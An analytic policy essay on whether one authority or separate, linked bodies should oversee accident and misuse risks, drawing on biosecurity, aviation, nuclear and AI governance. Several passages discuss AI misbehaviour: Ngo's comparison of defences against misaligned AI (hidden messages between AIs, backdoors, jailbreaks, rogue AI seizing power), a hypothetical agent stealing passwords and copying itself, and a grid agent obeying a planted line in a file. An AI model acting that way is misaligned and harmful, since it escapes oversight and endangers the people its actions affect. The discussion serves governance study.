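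The Risky Research Review Act mainly addresses this problem. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, supported it in *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*. The foundation had already argued that an independent commission, rather than NIH, should have the final say over such grants. The bill would also stop funders from controlling what the board sees. Applicants would have to state, under penalty of perjury, whether their research was high-risk, and agencies would have to notify the board of every life-science award at least 30 days in advance. The board could then identify high-risk projects that the funder had missed.

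Apart from the points about independence, the argument for putting accident and misuse risk under one authority rests mostly on gaps and duplication. According to Snyder and colleagues, a biotechnology company has nobody to ask about a customer whose behavior is odd but not bad enough to suggest terrorism. The CDC deals with active health hazards and the FBI with possible attacks. Several agencies may also repeat the same checks at the same laboratory, which has to stop work for each inspection. One high-containment institution said that compliance took more than $1 million and a thousand hours of staff time a year, but that covers all its obligations, so a merger would save only some of it.

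### Objections and replies

A merged agency may still favour one of its risks. According to The Express Tribune, Congress created the select agent programme after terrorist attacks, and one of the main concerns in GAO's study was that the programme paid too much attention to physical security and too little to biosafety. Regulators in Britain and Canada concentrate on biosafety, which GAO attributes to the accidents that led to oversight there. The events that lead to an agency's creation seem to shape its priorities for a long time, and formally making it responsible for both risks doesn't change that. Congress could require a minimum budget for each risk, but that would recreate part of the division inside the agency.

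Some life scientists oppose the whole idea. They told Snyder and colleagues that current oversight is sufficient, or that any change, even a simplification, would disrupt research. Snyder and colleagues reply that countries with more unified rules remain productive. Canada published 1,263 papers in biology and health per million people in 2020, compared with 874 in the United States. This suggests that strict regulation doesn't have to drive scientists away. But it is weak evidence about mergers, because Britain, which has a separate security office, published almost as many papers per person as Canada, and many other things affect how much scientists publish.

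A single authority would also have less exclusive control than its name implies. Snyder and colleagues list 16 related functions that would stay elsewhere, including the FBI's criminal investigations, export controls, worker protection and intelligence assessments. In a case like Reedley, their authority and the FBI would still have to decide when to call each other. Supporters can fairly answer that one boundary is easier to manage than a dozen, but the remaining one separates accidents from crimes, where the hardest disputes are likely to arise.

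Concentrating power also makes a bad appointment more damaging. Snyder and colleagues want a director whom the president could remove only for cause. In 2020, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in this way. An authority with similar powers would probably face the same problem. Congress could still make the authority independent of NIH and the CDC, but making it independent of a president who wanted fewer rules would be harder.

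### What carries over to AI

The argument for independence applies to AI with some changes. Governments pay for little of the training of frontier models, so the main conflict is between oversight and promotion rather than between oversight and funding. The UK AI Security Institute belongs to a department that also wants the British AI industry to grow, and the pending US bills that would create a regulator would put it in the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. Governments also buy AI systems, including for their armed forces. An office that found a serious fault in a model might have to report it to a minister who had just signed a contract to buy that model.

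Companies pay for most frontier AI, so grant conditions like NIH's would miss nearly all of it, but a licence like Canada's would not. Canada's way of covering new organisms is also attractive because developers release models far more often than biologists discover new pathogens, and a list of dangerous models would soon be out of date. But biologists can usually place an organism in a risk group from what they know about its relatives, while a new model's abilities are harder to infer from those of its predecessor. The danger also depends on how a model is used, since the same model may be harmless when it drafts letters and dangerous when it runs a power grid.

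Separate regulators for AI accidents and AI misuse would duplicate inspections, because both would want to test a model before release, read the logs of what it did and know who could copy its weights. This duplication would waste less time overall than it does in biology, where thousands of laboratories handle pathogens, because only a few companies train frontier models. A shortage of staff is a stronger reason for a single authority. Few people can evaluate an advanced model well, most of them can earn far more at an AI company, and two regulators would have to compete for the rest.

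An AI regulator might grow too close to the companies it oversees, because it would deal with the same few firms every week and depend on them for information and perhaps for its officials' next jobs. If those firms won over a single authority, there would be no second regulator to object. But splitting accidents from misuse would protect poorly against this, since the same companies could lobby both offices. Outside auditors, published findings and court review of the regulator's decisions would address the problem more directly.

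The streetlight problem may be the part of the biological argument that is most useful for AI. The frontier laws and bills tend to define catastrophic risk by what a model does, so an accidental blackout that kills people can fall outside them. If legislators want a single authority to cover such accidents, they will have to define its job by the seriousness of the harm, as Canada does for pathogens. The authority would then need engineers who understand power grids, or an arrangement with the energy regulator, which already employs such engineers.

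## The case that intent is the wrong dividing line

Some critics would stop using intent to divide AI oversight. An authority that judged events by the harm they caused would rarely need to know what anyone had meant to do. One argument against dividing by intent is that competition causes much of the danger, and that neither an accident office nor a misuse office would be responsible for it. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that once AI systems act for themselves, a harmful plan looks much the same whether a person or the AI started it.

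### Competition as a cause

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the division. Early commentary wrongly blamed the car's vision system. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe discuss the case in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a 2019 Lawfare article that set out the idea of structural risk.

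The Uber crash was an accident because nobody wanted the pedestrian to die. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the usual categories of accident and misuse draw attention to the last step before the harm, such as a careless engineer or a criminal. The pressure on Uber's engineers came earlier, and replacing the engineers would not have removed it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the problem to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

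Technology can also create dangerous pressure while working as its makers intended. Some historians argue, and others dispute, that Europe's railways helped cause the First World War because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Similarly, AI might help one country find another's hidden nuclear missiles. The second country would then have a reason to strike first in a crisis, because it would fear that it could no longer retaliate after an attack. The war might involve no AI, so neither an accident office nor a misuse office would have a case to investigate.

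Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to add a structural perspective to the existing two, accident and misuse. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Krueger (2023) asks people to stop making the distinction without caveats. Krueger thinks most of the risk of AI destroying humanity is structural, like climate change, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world but many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. In Krueger's view, "misuse" wrongly suggests a villain, while "accident" suggests that nobody could have seen the disaster coming, which excuses reckless developers.

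*Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) gives an example that could be called misuse, misalignment or an accident. Bob buys an AI system to plan his business strategy, although he suspects that such systems will control everything in a few hundred years. They eventually do, and they use all the universe's resources to keep 21st-century businesses thriving. Bob chose this knowingly, which sounds like misuse. The outcome fits the AI systems' goals but not their makers', which is misalignment. For the legislators who left the decision to Bob, it may have been an accident.

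### Replies to Krueger

Several commenters on Krueger's post disagreed about what "accident" implies. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's paper on AI safety and security, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah said "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point, but replied that talk of accidents leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

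This part of the dispute is mostly about words, since calling something an accident doesn't stop a regulator from punishing recklessness.

Other commenters defended the distinction itself. Rob Bensinger called the concepts "very natural", since developers either intended the harm or didn't. To Bensinger, a would-be dictator losing control of an AI is accident risk, because the dictator's wishes don't affect the outcome. Steven Byrnes finds the distinction useful with newcomers, who tend to assume that any warning about AI is about bad people using it. A commenter called zeshen compared AI with guns. Better safety procedures can stop a film crew from mistaking a real gun for a prop, while school shootings call for better laws and security, and wars call for better international relations.

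Krueger replied that AI is not much like a gun. Byrnes conceded that some catastrophes would be neither accident nor misuse, such as if two countries at war both used advanced AI and wiped out humanity in the crossfire.

Shah and colleagues, who include Dafoe, sort risks by the remedy they need and give structural risk its own area, beside misuse, misalignment and mistakes. A harm belongs there if no change to one person's behavior, or to one system's alignment or safety controls, would have prevented it. Its causes also build up slowly enough that people have time, in principle, to counteract them. One example is AI gradually taking over political and economic decisions. The paper leaves structural risks out of its technical plan because they often need new norms or institutions, which a developer can't easily supply.

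The Uber crash would not count as a structural risk under this definition, because one working brake would have prevented it. It was an accident with structural causes, some of which the National Transportation Safety Board identified. The board blamed the car's inattentive operator, but in 2019 it also criticised Uber's safety culture and Arizona's oversight of self-driving tests. The structural argument is therefore weakest in claiming that an accident office would ignore competition. Such an office can investigate incentives if its mandate allows, although it would still have nothing to investigate in the missile example.

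### What a regulator could do about competition

Expert opinion provides some evidence that competition is a serious risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated competitive dynamics among the most severe of 24 AI risks. On average, they gave competition a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, between late 2025 and late 2030. Their estimate fell to about 7% assuming practical, cost-effective safeguards, though they may have had different safeguards in mind. They gave weapons and cyberattacks a higher chance, 21%, but a race between developers could contribute to those too.

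Competition between AI developers could lead to both accidents and malicious use, so an office for accident risk and an office for malicious-actor risk would both have to deal with it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a test of how people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. As its title indicates, people took more risks when they were behind. A real company might behave differently, because it also has lawyers and a reputation to protect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability and the benefits of reliable products can offset competitive pressure, and that competition often works through other mechanisms rather than starting a disaster by itself. For example, a developer in a hurry might skip a safety test, which could lead to an accident, or protect its model badly, which could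 lead to a theft.

Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to spend three months testing a new model. If both test, each makes $10 billion. If only one tests, it makes $5 billion, while its rival gets to market first and makes $13 billion. If neither tests, each makes $7 billion, because faults drive customers away. Each developer makes more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, so both skip them and make $7 billion each instead of $10 billion.

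A $4 billion fine for skipping the tests would make testing more profitable for each developer, whatever the other did. A developer that skipped them alone would make $9 billion, instead of the $10 billion it could make by testing. If both skipped them, each would make $3 billion, but either could make $5 billion by testing. The fine would work equally well whether an accident office, a misuse office or a single authority imposed it, as long as it applied to both developers.

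If one of the developers is abroad and can't be fined, it will skip the tests. The domestic developer will still test, but it will make $5 billion instead of the $7 billion it made before the fine, and will probably lobby against the rule. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a country, but that this is harder between countries. Critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, have cited the danger of falling behind competitors.

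The structural argument thus gives little reason to prefer one domestic office to two. It better supports rules that bind every competitor, and treaties when some competitors are outside a country's jurisdiction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as evidence that countries can sometimes agree on such rules. Within a country, they think the biggest obstacle is usually that regulators lack resources and competence. They also recommend involving historians and social scientists, who study how bad outcomes can arise without anyone wanting them.

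### Misuse and misalignment by AI agents

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. A person using AI as a tool has to direct each harmful step, but can give an AI agent a harmful goal and leave it to work alone. The agent's behavior may then look the same as that of an AI that adopted such a goal by itself, "except for the very first bit".

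Imagine an agent that is stealing passwords and renting servers to run more copies of itself. An engineer reading its logs might see no sign of whether a criminal had told it to do this. In either case, the engineer would start by cutting off its access. Ngo lists several defences against misaligned AI that have close counterparts in defending against misuse:

| Against a misaligned AI | Against human misuse | What they have in common |
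|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the AI's behavior | Monitoring users and their conversations with the AI | Much of the same monitoring equipment |
| Detecting an AI that behaves well until it switches to another plan | Detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted in a model | Looking for inputs that radically change the AI's behavior |
| Stopping AIs from sending each other hidden messages | Stopping jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safety training | Blocking inputs that make an AI do something harmful |
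| Preventing a rogue AI from taking power | Preventing a few people from using AI to take power | Guarding against illegitimate concentrations of power |

Ngo proposes replacing the distinction with the concept of a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to gain power illegitimately, such as a terrorist group or a law-breaking company. Ngo thinks that defenders usually don't need to know whether humans or AIs are in charge, and that sometimes nobody will know.

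Ngo thinks the type of actor matters more than intent. A government worried about terrorists making bioweapons has a reason to keep capable models off the open internet. If it mainly fears other governments, it might want to release them, because hostile states will have such models anyway and open models could help defenders. The danger from a misaligned AI also depends on whether it is running on one server in the Bahamas, serving a company's million users, or working throughout a major military.

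The overlap in defences is the best-supported part of Ngo's argument. Shah and colleagues also use computer security against misaligned models, but they still keep the two risks separate. One difference, they argue, is that examining a model can be enough to tell whether it is misaligned on particular inputs, while assessing misuse also requires knowing how people will be able to use the model.

Some remedies for misalignment may make misuse easier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that a criminal has little use for an AI that ignores instructions. Training it to follow them more reliably makes it safer for honest users but also more useful to criminals. Designing an AI so that people can correct its goals has the same drawback, because someone who steals it could change those goals too. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests,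 but anyone able to retrain a model can undo this cheaply. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung focus mainly on future AI that outperforms people at all intellectual work, and they acknowledge that their conclusions are speculative.

This trade-off weakens the claim that misuse and misalignment are the same problem, but it is a good reason to make one office responsible for both. An office responsible only for misalignment might require a developer to make its model more obedient without considering who would be giving the model instructions.

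The weakest step in Ngo's argument is the inference from shared defences to the claim that it seldom matters who is in charge. Suppose engineers have shut down an agent that was stealing passwords. If a criminal gave it the goal, the police need to find the criminal, and other copies of the model may be safe to use. If the model developed the goal itself, there may be nobody to arrest, and every other copy is suspect. Knowing who started the attack may not help much during it, but the answer largely determines what to do afterwards.

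The coalition also covers only part of AI risk. An agent that overloads a transmission line by mistake isn't trying to gain power. Power can also become concentrated without anyone seeking it, and *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* doesn't treat that outcome as obviously less bad than a deliberate power grab. Ngo's argument therefore supports a single office for misuse and loss of control, but not one that also covers every AI accident.

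### Other ways to divide oversight

An alternative dividing line would have to classify events more clearly than intent does. The table applies five possible lines to the three events used earlier to compare AI laws: the stolen weights, the self-copying model and the accidental blackout that kills 60 people.

| Dividing line | Stolen weights | Self-copying model | Blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Misuse office | Accident office | Accident office |
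| Presence of an adversary, human or AI | Security office | Security office | Safety office |
| Type of actor | Depends on whether the thief works for a state | Unclear, because the model has left its developer | Depends on who was running the agent |
| Stage of development | Office for training and internal use | Office for training and internal use | Office for products |
| Severity | Depends on what the thief could do with the model | Depends on what the model could do | Catastrophic-risk office, if its threshold is 50 deaths |

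Governments already divide some biosecurity rules by actor. The Biological Weapons Convention binds states, while the select agent rules apply to laboratories and the people who work in them. AI governance might similarly have one office for criminals and small companies and another for frontier developers, armed forces and foreign governments, with each handling both misuse and loss of control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that the spread of powerful AI gives terrorists more opportunities and also makes loss of control more likely, because a pause is harder to coordinate among many developers.

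Dividing governance by the size of the actor is difficult because models and people move between actors. Criminals can steal a model from a large company, and a government can hire the criminals. Ngo admits to having no clear classification of coalitions beyond a range from small to large. An office for large actors would also have trouble supervising its own country's military.

Dividing oversight by stage would suit people who want to intervene before competition leads to harm. One office could oversee training and the developer's internal use of a model, and another could oversee products. The first office would handle both the theft and the self-copying without having to establish who was responsible. But developers often retrain models after release, so the two offices would have to work together whenever a product fault came from training.

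A division by severity would put catastrophic risks in one office and leave the rest to industry regulators and the police. One reason to treat severe harm differently, according to Shah and colleagues, is that society can't wait for it to happen before deciding how to prevent it. The highest-rated risk in the survey by Saeri and colleagues was "dangerous capabilities", a category that isn't defined by intent because such capabilities could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or malfunction.

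Legislators would have to choose a threshold, and existing ones vary widely. California's law starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while the survey's example of a catastrophe was more than a million deaths. A threshold based on actual harm would also exclude a model that copied itself and did nothing else. To include it, the office would have to judge how much harm the model could have done, which is harder than counting deaths but doesn't require knowing what anyone intended.

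## The case for separate bodies with required links

Supporters of linked authorities accept that nobody may know at first whether an event was an accident or an attack. They would let one body start work anyway, and the law would specify when it must share its findings, consult the other body or hand over the lead. Aviation and nuclear power already have rules of this kind. The American aviation rules link two agencies after a crash, and the nuclear rules apply inside the plant before anything has gone wrong.

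### Who leads after a plane crash

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation normally has priority over any other federal agency's. Title 49 of the U.S. Code lets other agencies take part, but not in determining the probable cause. The board's rules, reproduced on FindLaw, also give it first right of access to the wreckage.

If a federal law enforcement agency suspects an intentional crime and tells the board, the board keeps the lead but must preserve the evidence. The board gives up the lead to the FBI only if the Attorney General determines that the circumstances "reasonably indicate" a possible intentional criminal act.

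The board can continue its own investigation after that, and the agencies must exchange relevant information promptly. This is useful because an attack can expose a safety problem, such as a cockpit door that anyone could force open. Criminal investigators have little reason to study the door once they know who forced it.

Congress added the handover in November 2000, a few months after the board published its conclusion on TWA Flight 800. A 1977 agreement between the board and the FBI on accident investigations did not prevent their dispute over witnesses in 1996. Congress gave them a year to revise the agreement to fit the new law.

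Two cases soon tested the rule. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were obviously crimes, so the FBI led the investigation, while the board gave technical help and issued no accident report. Two months later, American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York, killing 265 people. Many feared another attack, but the board kept the lead. It concluded in 2004 that the co-pilot's excessive use of the rudder had torn off the tail fin, and it also criticised the rudder's design and the airline's training. Two cases are not many, but the second shows that accident investigators can stay in charge even when suspicion of terrorism is very high.

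But the rule favours the security side. The Attorney General has to consult the board's chair but doesn't need the chair's agreement, and the statute doesn't say when the FBI must give the lead back. If an AI law copied the rule exactly, a security official who wanted to keep a model's fault secret could take over the case by declaring a possible crime. The law could reduce this risk by requiring written reasons and the return of the lead once there was no longer evidence of a crime.

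### Checks before a change at a nuclear plant

A barrier that slows attackers at a nuclear power plant can also slow the fire brigade. *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), by an expert group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes several such conflicts. Guards might have to shoot towards equipment that keeps the reactor safe. Maintenance staff who cut the power to an area might also switch off its surveillance system.

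Many other precautions help with both risks. A concrete containment building holds radiation in and keeps attackers out. Engineers install backup systems in case one breaks down, so a saboteur has to disable several.

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors* (2009) requires operators to assess how a change could harm safety or security before making it. For example, before putting a locked gate across a corridor, an operator must consider whether it would delay staff in an emergency. If so, the operator must tell the appropriate people and compensate, perhaps by giving emergency crews a key. The same duty applies when a safety change might weaken security, and it covers unplanned work as well as planned projects.

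This regulation shows that even a single regulator may need required links, since the conflicts arise at the plant. It is not evidence that two regulators are better than one, because the NRC oversees both safety and security. The IAEA's experts note that many countries see advantages in a single regulator, and they call a mechanism for consultation and coordination essential where there are two.

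Operators usually share safety information widely and restrict security information, but a safety analysis may identify a sequence of failures that would release a lot of radiation. The experts would keep those details confidential because they would help a saboteur. They would also tell the public about security in general terms. An AI accident office would also need a security specialist's advice before publishing some of its findings.

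Separate nuclear safety and security bodies have worked together, though slowly. In 2017 WENRA, an association of European nuclear regulators, decided to set up a task force of safety and security experts, and a separate association of security regulators endorsed the task force's report. The IAEA has one advisory group for safety and another for security. The safety group wrote the 2010 report with the security group's help, but warned that it didn't necessarily reflect the security group's views. Thirteen years later, the two groups published a joint report (IAEA, 2023).

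### What attacks and accidents have in common

In *Anticipating Biological Risk*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Batalis (2024) traces two pathways to biological harm. In the first, an attacker decides to use a biological weapon, gathers information, obtains materials, produces the pathogen or toxin, prepares it for use and releases it. In the second, a researcher forms a hypothesis, plans an experiment, finds funding and materials, and begins the work, and then a spill or needle injury infects someone.

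The pathways differ most at the beginning and at the moment of release. In between, the attacker and the researcher may read the same papers, buy the same equipment and grow the same organism. After release, an infection can spread the same way whatever caused the release. The table applies this comparison to some of the safeguards Batalis discusses.

| Safeguard | Effect on an attack | Effect on a laboratory accident |
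|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and police work | Can stop a plot before release | Almost none |
| Laboratory training and containment | Little, unless the attacker works in the laboratory | Prevents exposure or limits the harm |
| Safety conditions on research grants | Little, because an attacker need not apply for a grant | Makes researchers plan for the risks before they start |
| Control of dangerous materials | Keeps them from people with no legitimate use for them | Keeps them from people who can't handle them safely |
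| Disease surveillance, tests and treatments | Limits the spread, and may deter an attacker who expects to fail | Limits the spread |

Batalis argues that policymakers need to know which pathway a safeguard is for, and that the US agencies responsible for biosafety and biosecurity need to coordinate much more. This fits separate but linked authorities fairly well, because police intelligence and laboratory training require different people but control of materials requires a shared system. Some experts want one central service to verify the customers of companies that sell biological materials and laboratory services. It could detect a customer who bought a little from each of several suppliers, even if no single supplier had seen anything odd. An accident office and a security office could both use the service without merging. Supporters of a single authority can cite the same overlap, though,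 and ask why two offices should share a system that one could run.

GovAI's 2026 biosafety agenda argues that most work on AI and biology has concentrated on deliberate misuse, and that policymakers should pay more attention to accidents. AI makes advanced biological work easier, so more people are likely to attempt it. Some will be what GovAI calls "grey zone" actors, including hobbyists, poorly funded laboratories, and newcomers with no biosafety staff. A security office looking for malice could easily ignore them, and a safety inspector might not know they exist.

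GovAI would require biosafety certification, or a similar assurance, before anyone could use AI models with sufficiently dangerous biological abilities. If a start-up wanted access to a model that can design viruses, a biosafety body would first check the start-up's containment and training, and the model's developer would refuse access until the start-up passed. Developers restrict such models mainly to prevent misuse, but under this rule the restriction would also prevent accidents.

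A certificate would show that the start-up could handle a virus safely, but not that its staff were honest. Bruce Ivins, the FBI's suspect in the anthrax case, worked in a well-equipped government laboratory. So the developer would still have to check who its users were and what they wanted. Certification also can't control models that anyone can download, and a hobbyist who failed the check might use one instead.

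GovAI's central registry of incidents and near misses would build on existing systems, such as reporting under the select agent programme, but would cover more laboratories and include work that uses AI. Laboratories would need to report events using a common set of categories. GovAI also wants insurers, funders and investors to consider biosafety standards, and automated laboratories to have rules for when an experiment must stop for review.

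These measures would leave plenty of work for security specialists. GovAI describes laboratory accidents as frequent, and misuse as rarer but often more severe. It presents biosafety as a foundation for defences against deliberate attacks, though such attacks would still need measures of their own.

### One near miss under three designs

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent that helps run a power grid reads a contractor's maintenance file and prepares to shut down a substation that supplies a hospital. An engineer notices and cancels the command, so nobody loses power. The file contains a line telling the agent to shut down the substation. Somebody may have left it there after a training exercise, or planted it to test whether the agent would obey. Six other utilities use the same agent.

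The utility has three days to report the near miss, and it assumes the line was a mistake. On day 12, the contractor discovers that a stranger logged in to its account and edited the file.

| | Separate bodies, no required link | Single authority | Linked authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | The utility tells the accident office | The utility tells the authority, which gives the case to its accident team | The utility tells the accident office, which must copy the report to the security office within a day |
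| Days 4 to 11 | The accident office advises the utility to check its files | The accident team can ask the security team for advice | The accident office leads, and the security office tells the contractor to keep its login records |
| Day 12 | The contractor tells the security office, which has never heard of the near miss | The contractor tells the authority, which moves the case to its security team | The security office takes the lead, and the accident office keeps studying why the agent obeyed |
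| Warning to the other utilities | None until the public notice | Confidential, once the authority's head approves it | Confidential, by day 14 |
| Publication | Day 30, including the wording that misled the agent | A summary, when the authority's head decides | A summary, once the developer has fixed the fault |
| Where somebody could drop the case | Between the offices, on day 3 and again on day 12 | Inside the authority, where one team may not consult the other | In the security office's inbox, or in a dispute over who leads |

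With separate bodies, the accident office would find a stray line in a file, and the security office would find a break-in at a contractor. Both could do their jobs competently without learning that an intruder had tried to cause a blackout. The accident office's notice would also show other attackers what to write in such a file.

A single authority could do everything that the linked authorities do, and perhaps sooner, because it could move the case without a formal transfer. But outsiders would find it harder to notice its failures. If the whole accident team joined the hunt for the intruder, there might be nobody left to work out why the agent had obeyed a line in a file, and no other office would be waiting for the answer. Linked authorities would reduce that risk, but both would have to read every report, including many about harmless mistakes.

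Repairing the fault could create a new danger under any of the designs. The quickest fix would be to stop the agent from reading outside files, but the agent might then miss a contractor's genuine warning that a cable was overheating. A rule like the NRC's would make the utility consider that risk before changing anything.

The example favours linked authorities because an apparent accident turned out to be an attack. If the line had been left over from an exercise, an accident office could have handled most of the case well on its own.

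### When links fail

Critics of linked authorities argue that links fail when officials are under pressure. An office dealing with an emergency will put its own work first, and after a disaster each body can blame the other. The Winnipeg case supports this argument, because the intelligence service's warning about the two scientists reached the right organisation but was not enough.

Political pressure can also weaken a link over time. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed to replace its regulation on conflicts between safety and security with a more general requirement elsewhere in its rules. Operators would still have to evaluate and manage changes so that they don't harm safety or security. The NRC considers the existing level of detail more appropriate for guidance, which operators don't have to follow. The proposal is part of a large package responding to a presidential order to cut unnecessary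 burdens. The NRC expects the whole package to save at least $561 million over 30 years, nearly all of it for industry.

The package was not final by late October, when the NRC completed its first major change to reactor regulations under the same order (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*). The NRC is a single regulator, so its proposal does not support merging agencies. A merged agency can also drop a check that costs too much, and the public may never find out if the check is only an internal procedure. The NRC had to publish its proposal and invite comments because the check was in a regulation.

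Supporters of required links reply that the law can make one body responsible at each stage, as it does after a plane crash. Congress can also require that body to report delays. Since 2024, the National Transportation Safety Board has had to tell two congressional committees when an accident report takes more than two years, and update them every 90 days until the report is finished.

An AI law could require an office that receives a warning to reply by a deadline, stating what it will do and which official made the decision. In Winnipeg, such a rule would have forced the health agency either to restrict the scientists' access or to record its reasons for not doing so. Officials could still meet the deadline with an empty reply, but investigators would later know who had signed it.

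Joint exercises would also help. The IAEA's experts recommend them, and give the example of attackers entering a plant and trying to cause an accident. The guards deal with the intruders first, but staff soon have to attend to the reactor, and the exercise tests whether either group makes the other's job harder. The experts also advise deciding in advance, as far as possible, which situations are too urgent for consultation. AI regulators could rehearse a case in which a model's weights are leaving a developer's servers and nobody knows whether a thief or the model is responsible.

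Rules about who leads an investigation don't settle every disagreement. For example, the accident regulator might think a new model is ready for release while the security regulator thinks criminals could steal it too easily. The law could let either regulator block the release, which would be cautious but slow. It could instead let a minister decide, but if that happened often, the minister would in effect be running a single authority.

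## Can risks be sorted by intent? Gain-of-function research and AI agents

Separate offices for accidents and misuse need a way to decide which should take a case. The obvious test is whether anyone meant to cause harm. US officials have had fifteen years to try that test on experiments in which scientists make a dangerous virus spread more easily to learn how it might do so in nature. These experiments are the most disputed form of gain-of-function research, a broad term for experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. Officials first treated them as a misuse risk, then mainly as an accident risk, and later as both, although the experiments changed little.

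### Flu that spread between ferrets

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but in the 2000s scientists estimated that it killed about 60% of those who caught it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). It doesn't spread easily between people. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams announced that they had altered the virus to pass through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble human ones. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. One purpose of the research was to learn which mutations to watch for in wild viruses.

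People worried that someone would read Fouchier's and Kawaoka's papers and copy the virus, but nobody suspected the two scientists themselves of wanting to hurt anyone. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work.

In March 2012 the board changed its mind and voted for full publication of both revised papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Fouchier's revised paper made clear that ferrets which caught the virus through the air had not died of it. Officials had also failed to find a practical way of giving the missing details only to flu researchers. The Dutch government still made Fouchier get an export licence before sending the final version abroad, under rules meant to stop the spread of weapons.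 Both papers came out by the end of June.

Leaving out the details would not have made an accident any less likely, because the virus in the freezer would have been just as infectious. Flu researchers dealt with both risks more directly in January 2012, when they began a voluntary halt to such experiments that lasted a year. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes the new government rules that followed the halt.

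The first US policy on dual-use research had appeared in March 2012, the same week as the board's second vote. It required funding agencies to check their projects for work with any of 15 agents and toxins, including H5N1, that fell into one of seven categories, such as making an agent easier to transmit. If somebody could readily misapply the results, the agency had to work out a plan with the scientist to reduce the risk. A second policy gave universities a similar duty in September 2014.

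These rules did depend on intent, but only the intent of unknown readers. However good the scientist's own intentions were, a reviewer had to consider what a stranger might do with the results. That is a reasonable question to ask about a paper, but an official can't use the answer to decide whether the project belongs with an accident office or a misuse office, since the same virus could also escape.

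### From attackers to accidents

In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for certain experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to transmit. The Congressional Research Service attributes the pause to the argument over the H5N1 studies and to a series of unrelated accidents in government laboratories, including the CDC's. The NIH institute for infectious diseases sent 18 letters to 14 institutions identifying projects it thought the pause covered.

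The accidents made officials less confident that even good laboratories could contain a dangerous pathogen, although they had not involved the ferret viruses and revealed nothing new about terrorists. A project that had been acceptable in 2012, once the board stopped worrying that readers might misuse the research, became unacceptable in 2014 because of the risk of a laboratory accident.

The White House published guidance for a new review system in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services adopted its own version that December, which let the department fund such work again. No other department adopted one. A project needed the extra review if it was likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease. Reviewers no longer had to choose between accidents and misuse, because they considered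 both.

The difficulty was deciding which projects met the definition. Four projects reached departmental review. Researchers modified three to make them acceptable for funding, and the department didn't fund the fourth, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). From late 2017 to mid-2024, NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents covered by the dual-use policies. The comparison shows how little research the new framework reached, though it doesn't prove that NIH missed anything, because most of that work would not have made a pandemic more likely. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2022), critics complained that the reviews were largely secret and ignored projects without government money.

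The best-known dispute over the definition concerns an experiment that NIH helped fund at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Researchers there took the spike proteins of eight other coronaviruses, which the viruses use to attach to cells, and put them into a bat virus called WIV1. The resulting viruses could infect human cells. Critics argued that the 2014 pause and then the 2017 framework should have covered this work. Defenders replied that WIV1 could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not enhanced it, and NIH reportedly agreed. The two sides could agree on the facts of the experiment and still disagree about whether the rules applied.

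After the Covid-19 pandemic began, accidents became the main public concern about this research. The bat viruses that scientists had manipulated in US-funded studies in Wuhan were only distantly related to the Covid-19 virus, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). But a House subcommittee concluded in 2024 that the pandemic had probably begun with a laboratory or research accident, though its Democratic members thought natural spread from animals was also plausible. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed could not identify any outbreak that had definitely come from gain-of-function research of concern, while the eighth thought "beyond a reasonable doubt" that Covid-19 had come from it.

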